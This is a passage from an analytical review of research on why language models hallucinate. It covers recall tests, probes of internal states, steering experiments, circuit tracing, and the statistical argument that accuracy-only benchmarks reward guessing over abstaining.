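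Paraphrasing also can't reveal when a misleading question caused the error. A paraphrase has to keep the question's meaning, so if the user's question includes a false year, the paraphrases will too. The model might fail every time and receive the label "confabulation", even if it would have answered correctly without the false year. Users sometimes include misleading details like this in their questions, but TriviaQA and SimpleQA seldom do.

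A confabulation could come from a missing fact, a false training text or a stored fact that none of the paraphrases brought out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model has a piece of knowledge "cannot be verified from the outside".

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

Some tests give the model more help than a paraphrase does. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail when the question is reversed.

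To tell these cases apart, the researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the passage that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and having it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction. The models answered everything eight times and passed a question only if more than half of the gradable answers were right, which guards against lucky guesses better than counting a single success.

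By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. In the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

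When these models get one of these facts wrong, then, they are more likely to have failed to recall it than to lack it. Zheng and colleagues had attributed most of GPT-3.5's factual errors to missing facts, but they tested an older model and did not give it the surrounding text.

The study sets a stricter standard for recall than for storage, which makes recall failures look more common. A model needs to pass only one of the two storage tasks, but it has to pass all four recall questions. If it can say where Oasis first played but can't name the band from the club, the fact counts as not recalled. Calderon and colleagues chose this deliberately because they believe real knowledge shouldn't depend on phrasing or direction. The 25–33% therefore includes facts that the models can sometimes recall. Models have probably also learned Wikipedia more thoroughly than most other sources, so the 95–98%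 may not hold for facts from elsewhere.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave a much smaller hint. They supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. If the answer was the 2023 Nobel laureate Jon Fosse, the hint might be "Jon". They tested 16 open models, including the two Kim and colleagues used, on three sets of English questions. They left out one-token answers, where the hint would be the whole answer. Supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the benefit didn't come simply from being given a first token.

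Sok and colleagues point out that the hint carries information. Someone who has never heard of Fosse could make a better guess after seeing "Jon". The hint helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Llama 3.1 70B gained 8.9 percentage points in Russian and 20.3 in English.

The researchers therefore looked for signs that the models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When they compared correct and incorrect beginnings of the same type and similar probability, the models continued the correct ones with more confidence. The models could also get most of the corrected errors right on their own if they reasoned first. Many of the facts were probably stored. Some of the errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations may also involve stored facts, since their test doesn't allow hints.

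### Is the prompt or the model to blame?

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to divide the blame between the prompt and the model. They gave five open models the same tasks in five styles: a plain question, a question with worked examples, one with detailed instructions, one that encourages step-by-step reasoning, and a vague or misleading one. They then calculated a score for prompt sensitivity:

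$$\mathrm{PS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|H_i-\bar H\right|$$

Here $H_i$ is the model's hallucination rate with prompt style $i$, and $\bar H$ is its average over all $n$ styles. A score of 0.08 means that the rate with each style differs from $\bar H$ by 8 percentage points on average. A second score, model variability, measures the same kind of variation across models for a fixed prompt.

| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published verdict |
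|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.091 | 0.045 | Mostly the prompt |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Mostly the model |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| "Gwen" | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |

The paper's verdicts on the models are poorly supported. The formula for model variability compares several models on one prompt, so it can't give each model its own score, yet the table lists one for each. The cutoffs between "high" and "low" are the medians, 0.079 and 0.057, so about half the models will always count as high, however small the differences are. Adding a sixth model could also change the verdicts on the other five. Mistral is below both cutoffs, so it should be "unclassified" under the paper's rules, but the paper calls it "mixed".

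The prompts also differ in more than clarity. The example of a step-by-step prompt eventually states that the capital of Switzerland is Bern, while the misleading one suggests Geneva. Hallucination rates were 18.1% with step-by-step prompts and 38.3% with vague ones. If the real prompts resembled these examples, part of that gap arises because one kind of prompt states the right answer and the other suggests a wrong one. The paper also reports hallucination rates for GPT-4, although its limitations section lists GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate.

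Anh-Hoang and colleagues are also inconsistent about individual errors. They attribute one error to the prompt and another to the model, although a different prompt removed both. In the first case, LLaMA 2 generated the claim that Marie Curie invented penicillin, and a step-by-step prompt produced a correct statement about her. In the second, DeepSeek generated the claim that Pluto is the largest planet in the solar system, and a prompt with examples corrected it.

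Anh-Hoang and colleagues also assume that an error shared by several models probably comes from the prompt. But models trained on similar web pages can learn the same falsehood. When LLaMA 2 answered that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, the researchers again blamed the prompt. The question was clear, and the answer is a popular myth that the model could have learned from many training texts.

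*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) addresses the narrower and more tractable problem of finding which words in a prompt trigger a particular hallucination. The method randomises the surrounding text and measures how often the hallucination still appears. If it keeps appearing when the same few words are left in place, those words are probably the trigger. The paper proposes that this happens because the words are more often associated with the false answer than with the true one, and the researchers found supporting evidence in the model's training data.

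In the Ebola vaccine example, this method might show whether "2021" came from the year in the user's question or from the vaccine's name. If it came from the name, someone would still have to search the training data for the false date, which outsiders can rarely do.

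## What do a model's internal states show that its answers do not?

Anyone with a model's weights can examine its internal states, the numbers it computes while answering. These states often indicate whether an answer is right, even when the wording expresses no doubt. By altering them, researchers have also learned part of why a model invents an answer instead of declining. Most of the evidence, though, shows only that certain states accompany errors, not that they cause them.

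The broadest of these studies, by Orgad and colleagues, used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. The topics of its ten datasets included trivia, film roles, arithmetic, film reviews and the meaning of pronouns.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token. LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models in Duan, Yang and Tam's *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. An answer of 50 tokens therefore produces about 6.5 million numbers. Nobody can read these directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Orgad and colleagues did it like this:

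1. Ask the model thousands of questions and let it answer freely.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong against the answer key, leaving out refusals.
3. Take the vector from one layer at one token of each answer.
4. Train the probe to predict the mark from the vector.
5. Test it on new questions.

Their probe was a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the vector, $w$ is a list of weights (one for each number in $h$) and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Such a probe can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it can't find the answer to a trivia question by itself. If it succeeds on new questions, the vector must already contain information related to correctness.

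### Which word to read

Earlier researchers usually applied the probe to the last token of the answer or of the question. But the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." continues to other details after naming the capital. Orgad and colleagues instead applied the probe to the exact answer, here "Hartford", which they defined as the words that would change whether the response is correct if they were changed.

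The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect) for Mistral-7b-instruct. Winobias tests whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to, both when the right reading fits a gender stereotype and when it goes against one.

| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest score the model gave any token of the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
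| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 on TriviaQA before the model had written anything. Since there was no answer yet, the probe probably picked up how well the model could handle that kind of question. The signal weakened as the model wrote, then peaked at the exact answer.

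Orgad and colleagues' full results are more mixed than their statement that their probe consistently beat the other methods. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability of any token in the exact answer did as well as the probe for both base models (0.85 against 0.84 for Mistral-7b, and 0.82 for both methods with Llama3-8b), so these models' internal states added nothing to what the output probabilities already showed. The probe led only for the instruct versions, perhaps because further training made their probabilities a poorer guide. On Winobias, the probe led by at least 0.28 for all four models.

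The method for locating the exact answer could also have helped the probe a little. For open-ended questions, the software searched the text for the reference answer and, if it found no match, had a language model pick out the answer. Right and wrong answers therefore often went through different procedures. If the two procedures tended to stop at slightly different tokens, the probe could have learned that difference. This is unlikely to explain the improvement on Winobias, where the possible answers are known in advance and the search needs no language model.

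### Does a probe work on other tasks?

A probe that worked on any question would suggest that models have a single internal signal for truth. To test this, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tried it on the other nine. Most of the probes scored above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but a method that used only the model's logits (the numbers it converts into word probabilities) usually did about as well. Training on one dataset therefore seldom gave a probe an advantage over that method on another.

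Their measure was also generous. If a probe consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones on a new dataset, they reversed its score and counted that as a success, because the probe had still separated the two groups. Someone using the probe on unlabelled answers wouldn't know to reverse its score.

Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills. Those trained on one set of factual questions worked on others, and those trained on one common-sense reasoning task worked on other such tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several internal signals of truth, each tied to a skill. A hospital that wanted such an error detector would therefore probably have to train it on labelled medical answers.

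This result complicates their own definition of hallucination. They counted all errors together to draw general conclusions, but a wrong sum and a wrong capital city apparently involve different internal states. A category can be too broad for studying internal states, just as it can for studying outputs.

### Sorting errors by repeated answers

Orgad and colleagues then looked for different kinds of error within one dataset, TriviaQA. They had each model answer every question 30 more times, drawing each word at random from the model's own probabilities, and sorted the questions by the mix of answers. For example, when asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, Mistral-7b-instruct gave 22 different answers and named the right author, Frederick Forsyth, once.

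They trained a separate probe to recognise each type from the model's ordinary answer, in which it always picks the most probable next word. The last four columns give the AUC of these probes.

| Type | What the 30 answers look like | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama3-8b | Llama3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | No answer at least half the time | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
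| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The list includes "consistently correct" because a model that usually answers a question correctly can still sometimes get it wrong. The types can overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA.

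The probes recognised "many answers" well but did only a little better than chance on "consistently incorrect". Consistent errors are also the hardest to catch from the answers alone. Anyone who asks twice will become suspicious of a model that gives 22 different authors for a novel, but if it gives the same wrong author every time, asking again only makes the answer look more reliable. Orgad and colleagues suggest giving the model documents to consult when a probe flags a consistently incorrect answer, but on factual questions this is the type their probes were worst at flagging.

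Scores for consistent errors were higher on other datasets, at 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias and 0.69 to 0.91 on arithmetic. But a Winobias question has only two candidate answers, so a model that isn't consistently right is usually consistently wrong. Detecting consistent errors on Winobias is therefore almost the same task as telling right answers from wrong ones.

As Orgad and colleagues acknowledge, they defined the error types by analysing the model's outputs, and used its internal states only to predict which type a question belonged to. The probe's practical advantage is that it needs one answer per question instead of 30. Orgad and colleagues didn't test whether the model's output probabilities could predict the types equally well, which seems quite possible for the "many answers" type.

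### Right answers that a model seldom gives

In one experiment, the researchers used the probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question, taking the answer it scored highest. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7b-instruct got right under four ways of choosing.

| Questions | Ordinary answer | Random choice | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
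| All | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, but right at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers, at least one of them right | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

In the last three groups, the probe's choice beat the ordinary answer by 33 to 46 percentage points. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer.

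Across all questions, the probe raised accuracy by only eight points, and it beat the most frequent answer by four. It did worse than the most frequent answer on questions that the model mostly got right, and nobody can tell which group a question belongs to without already knowing the answer. For base Mistral-7b, the probe's choice was right on 62% of TriviaQA questions, slightly below the ordinary answer (63%) and the most frequent one (65%). On arithmetic, the probe raised the same model's accuracy from 25% to 60%, compared with 49% for the most frequent answer.

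Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. Their results support a weaker claim, that the model may be able to tell the right answer from a wrong one once it has written it, but not produce it reliably. A person who can't think of a name may likewise recognise it on seeing it. The probe could identify "Blaenavon" only after the model had written it in one of the 30 attempts, which doesn't show that the model represented Blaenavon during the 29 attempts that produced "Caerleon".

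Duan and colleagues had found a related difference by supplying the answers themselves. They gave LLaMA-2 models questions from TruthfulQA, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, followed by either a true answer ("Nothing happens") or a false one ("You grow watermelons in your stomach"). They took the last layer's vector after the question ($s_1$), after the false answer ($s_2$) and after the true answer ($s_3$), and calculated

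$$\text{awareness}=\cos(s_1,s_2)-\cos(s_1,s_3)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means the true answer changed the model's state more than the false one did. Scores were positive on average for all three models tested. "Awareness" is a strong word for a difference between two angles, though, and the true and false answers also differed in length and style. The models hadn't written the false answers, so the experiment examines how they process errors, not how they come to make them.

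In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this "hidden knowledge" more formally, using one measure for both what a model encodes and what it expresses. Every model they tested encoded more than it expressed, though the size of the gap varied. In extreme cases, a model encoded an answer perfectly by this measure but was very unlikely to generate it even once in many attempts. Choosing among 30 answers is unlikely to help in those cases, because the right one will probably not be among them.

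### Does a probe find the cause?

Orgad and colleagues present their approach as a way towards the root causes of hallucinations, which categories based on human judgement can miss. The approach avoids some of the problems with intrinsic and extrinsic labels, but a probe still learns from outputs that people or programs have marked right or wrong. If "author" is marked wrong because the answer key lists only "playwright", the probe learns to treat "author" as an error.

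A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of several simple objects and asked whether it contained a particular one, such as a blue sphere. Their probes could read the colours and number of the other objects from the models' internal states with near-perfect accuracy, although the question was only about the sphere. They stress that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it affects the answer. Likewise, a model's internal states could contain a signal of whether its answer is correct without that signal affecting the answer.

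Researchers can also find patterns that mean very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time appeared to show activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, and even some methods that test for causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on new questions, which rules out the simplest kind of false pattern. They didn't report results for the same probes on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the signal comes from superficial features of the questions and answers.

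To show that a state causes an error, researchers have to change the state and see whether the error changes too, as Dziri and colleagues did with training data.

### Changing whether a model recognises a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made such changes in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

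They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_j a_j d_j+b$$

Here $x$ is the state, each $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given state. The researchers looked for directions that were present for known names and absent for unknown ones, or the reverse. The best directions worked for all four kinds of name and came from the middle layers. One was present for the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", the latter given as a Beatles song, while another was present for the real Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

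To test whether the directions mattered, they added one to the model's state while it answered:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The test put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which sometimes declines to answer such questions. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time, and removing that direction from the weights made it decline much less often. The researchers compared these results with those from ten random directions to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect.

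The reverse effect is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "known" direction, the model invented facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Over the whole test, however, adding this direction reduced refusals only slightly. They also used values of $\alpha$ that made the added vector about twice as long as the state itself, which may push the model into conditions that never occur in ordinary use. Effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

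Even so, this is better evidence about causes than a probe can give, because changing the directions makes refusals more or less common. The researchers also found that the "unknown" direction works partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

### Why did the model invent a citation?

Researchers at Anthropic traced the same decision through Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the work in March 2025 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Their diagrams showed which internal features pushed the model towards its next word. A feature here is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a particular idea or situation.

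The model declined to name the sport played by Michael Batkin, whose name it didn't recognise. The diagrams suggest that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this group, so the model answers that he plays basketball. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

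The researchers then looked at an error the model made without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It answered that it couldn't name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known. For Karpathy, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to name a paper.

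The model probably recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it also had information about his papers. The main taxonomies wouldn't show this because they label the false claim, not its cause. If so, chatbots should invent answers more often about obscure details of famous people than about people whose names they don't recognise. Researchers could test this without access to the weights.

Recognising Karpathy's name explains why the model answered, but not fully why it chose that paper. The researchers suggest that it made a plausible guess based on his association with deep learning. The same recognition mechanism might explain why a chatbot gave a year for the Ebola vaccine instead of abstaining, but not why it chose 2021.

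The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers' changes had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The case study covers one invented citation, so it can't show how many other hallucinations arise in the same way.

### Do intrinsic and extrinsic errors differ inside the model?

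The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, the oldest in the field, should help explain what causes hallucinations if it matches a difference inside the model. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested detectors on each type separately in six open models. They credit the types to Ji and colleagues but use them much as *HalluLens* does, so extrinsic errors depart from the training data and intrinsic errors depart from the input.

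One kind of detector has the model answer ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Another uses the model's attention weights. For each new token $t$, Hajji and colleagues averaged the attention to the $m$ tokens of the input:

$$a_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}A_{t,i}$$

They combined this average with the token's probability and the confidence carried over from earlier tokens. A model that attends little to the passage it is supposed to use may be relying on knowledge stored in its parameters instead.

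Comparing repeated answers detected extrinsic errors well but generally failed to detect intrinsic ones. Measuring the model's attention to the input was better suited to those. A plausible reason is that a model may make the same error about a passage every time, so its answers agree.

This suggests that the two types need different detectors, but it doesn't establish that they have different causes. The extrinsic tests asked closed-book questions about Wikipedia facts and made-up things, while the intrinsic tests supplied a passage, which sometimes lacked the answer or contradicted real-world facts. The passage could therefore account for the difference. Consistent with this, Orgad and colleagues found that on HotpotQA the AUC of their probes at the exact answer was 0.04 to 0.10 lower when the model had the relevant documents than when it didn't. A fairer test would keep the passage and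 question the same and compare answers that contradict the passage with answers that add to it.

### How complete can an explanation be?

Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a full account of how a model produces any given answer, including its mistakes. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such an account had proved difficult and that the team had shifted to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team is having more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

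Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still study internal states. Part of Anthropic's new work is finding what caused particular cases of unwanted behaviour, which is closer to the Karpathy example than to a complete theory.

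*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, sparse autoencoders would be less necessary, because the network's own parts would already make sense. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and one of the essay's main results concerns image models. Even if the hypothesis also holds for language models, explaining an invented citation would still require working out how a great many neurons combined to produce it.

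## Why do training and scoring lead models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained to imitate text will make up some facts even if every sentence in its training data is true, and that most tests then reward it for guessing. Their argument is purely statistical, so it doesn't depend on a taxonomy of errors or access to a model's internal states. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

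### From judging statements to writing them

The first half of the argument concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that is bad at judging whether statements are valid must also write invalid ones. The steps are these:

1. Divide all plausible statements of some kind into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements.
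2. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the base model as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it.
4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the errors the model would write.

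The result is a lower bound on the model's error rate:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an invalid statement.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong.
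- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that score above the threshold.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors in what the model writes. The judge accepts a false statement only when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. That statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. When the judge rejects true statements, the model has given each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true statements can't account for much of that total, so most of it goes to false ones.

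For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is wrong only about the right date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No date scores above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then $1-1/364$, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same figure.

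The term $\delta$ matters because a model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. If only 10% of the relevant training text is "I don't know", the model's $\delta$ is 0.9 and the bound no longer requires any errors. Pretraining discourages this behavior because, whenever $\delta$ is above zero, the model could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down together.

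Later training can undo this calibration, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

### Facts that appear once

The bound's value depends on how often the judge fails. Kalai and colleagues calculate that rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can only guess any birthday that its training text doesn't contain.

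An old statistical method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how many such facts are missing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern one that the text never gave. This assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the text mentions it. With $N$ training statements and a single-appearance share of $\text{sr}$, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

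$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million statements, a single-appearance share of 20% and perfect calibration, the model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. With a million statements, this minimum falls to about 8% because the estimate is less certain.

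A model can get every single-appearance fact right and still make this many errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and picks a random date for the others. Its error rate is still about 20%. The errors are all on birthdays missing from the training data, and the share of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing. A real model may also forget some of the facts that appear once, which would add to its errors.

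The same imaginary model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as its training text does for each question, whether or not it has learned the answer. Imitating text therefore doesn't teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. People also seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so the training text contains few examples of abstaining on such questions.

This part of the argument extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which covered only arbitrary facts and left out prompts and abstentions. That paper gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear exactly once in the training data, about half of the such posts a calibrated model writes will be false.

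References to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for pretrained models to invent them. Their result therefore doesn't explain invented citations, which are among the best-known hallucinations. These may have other causes, such as a model having too little capacity to store every title.

The 2025 version also covers models that fit a learnable pattern badly. An older type of model that predicts from only the last two words makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", so across the two sentences the model must be wrong at least half the time.

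### Can a model escape by being badly calibrated?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the earlier result on models small enough to control completely. The models learned word pairs from 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay below that share because miscalibration also rose, and the lower bound in the earlier result is the share minus miscalibration.

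They then deliberately miscalibrated language models by repeating some training examples. In one test, they trained T5-Small on made-up biographies, about 28% of which appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the model's hallucinations by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions then levelled off, whereas it kept improving without the repetition.

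In two GPT-2 models, however, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that Kalai and Vempala's theory requires, but a model can still hallucinate more than that. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so it is not a test by sceptics of their theory.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that hallucination depends on "innovation", the probability that a model writes statements absent from its training data. They prove that, under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data won't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

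The proof depends heavily on the assumptions that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen. The proof therefore doesn't show that originality and accuracy conflict in general.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

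Developers train base models further before release, and could teach them to abstain at that stage. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little reason to do so, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai's team checked score this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know".

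Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60 with no errors. The other guesses and, on average, scores 64 with 36 errors. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts the guessing model first, because abstaining scores zero and any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, raises the expected score.

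The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question's instructions. For a chosen threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The table gives the average score for an answer with a 60% or 80% chance of being right.

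| Threshold $t$ | Points lost for an error | Average score at 60% | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3. With a one-point penalty, the guessing model in the earlier example would average 28 points and the cautious one would still score 60. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, already uses that penalty. Epoch AI's instruction not to abstain corresponds to a threshold of 0.

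Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing. They also want the confidence threshold stated in each benchmark, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. A model that follows a 75% threshold perfectly can still be wrong on up to a quarter of the questions it answers, so such scoring would not necessarily eliminate hallucinations, although Vempala (2025) presents it as a way to do so in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

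Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on most benchmarks, but their claim that this scoring leads models to guess has weaker support. They don't train a model under two scoring rules to see whether it guesses less under one of them. Their remark that models are always in "test-taking" mode is also an exaggeration. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when allowed to abstain, did so more often on questions where its confidence was low, even when no confidence threshold was stated. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as other predictors, such as question difficulty.

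### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The proposal to state the threshold and the scoring rule in the prompt has mostly not worked so far. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested it on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

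| Prompt | No rule | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

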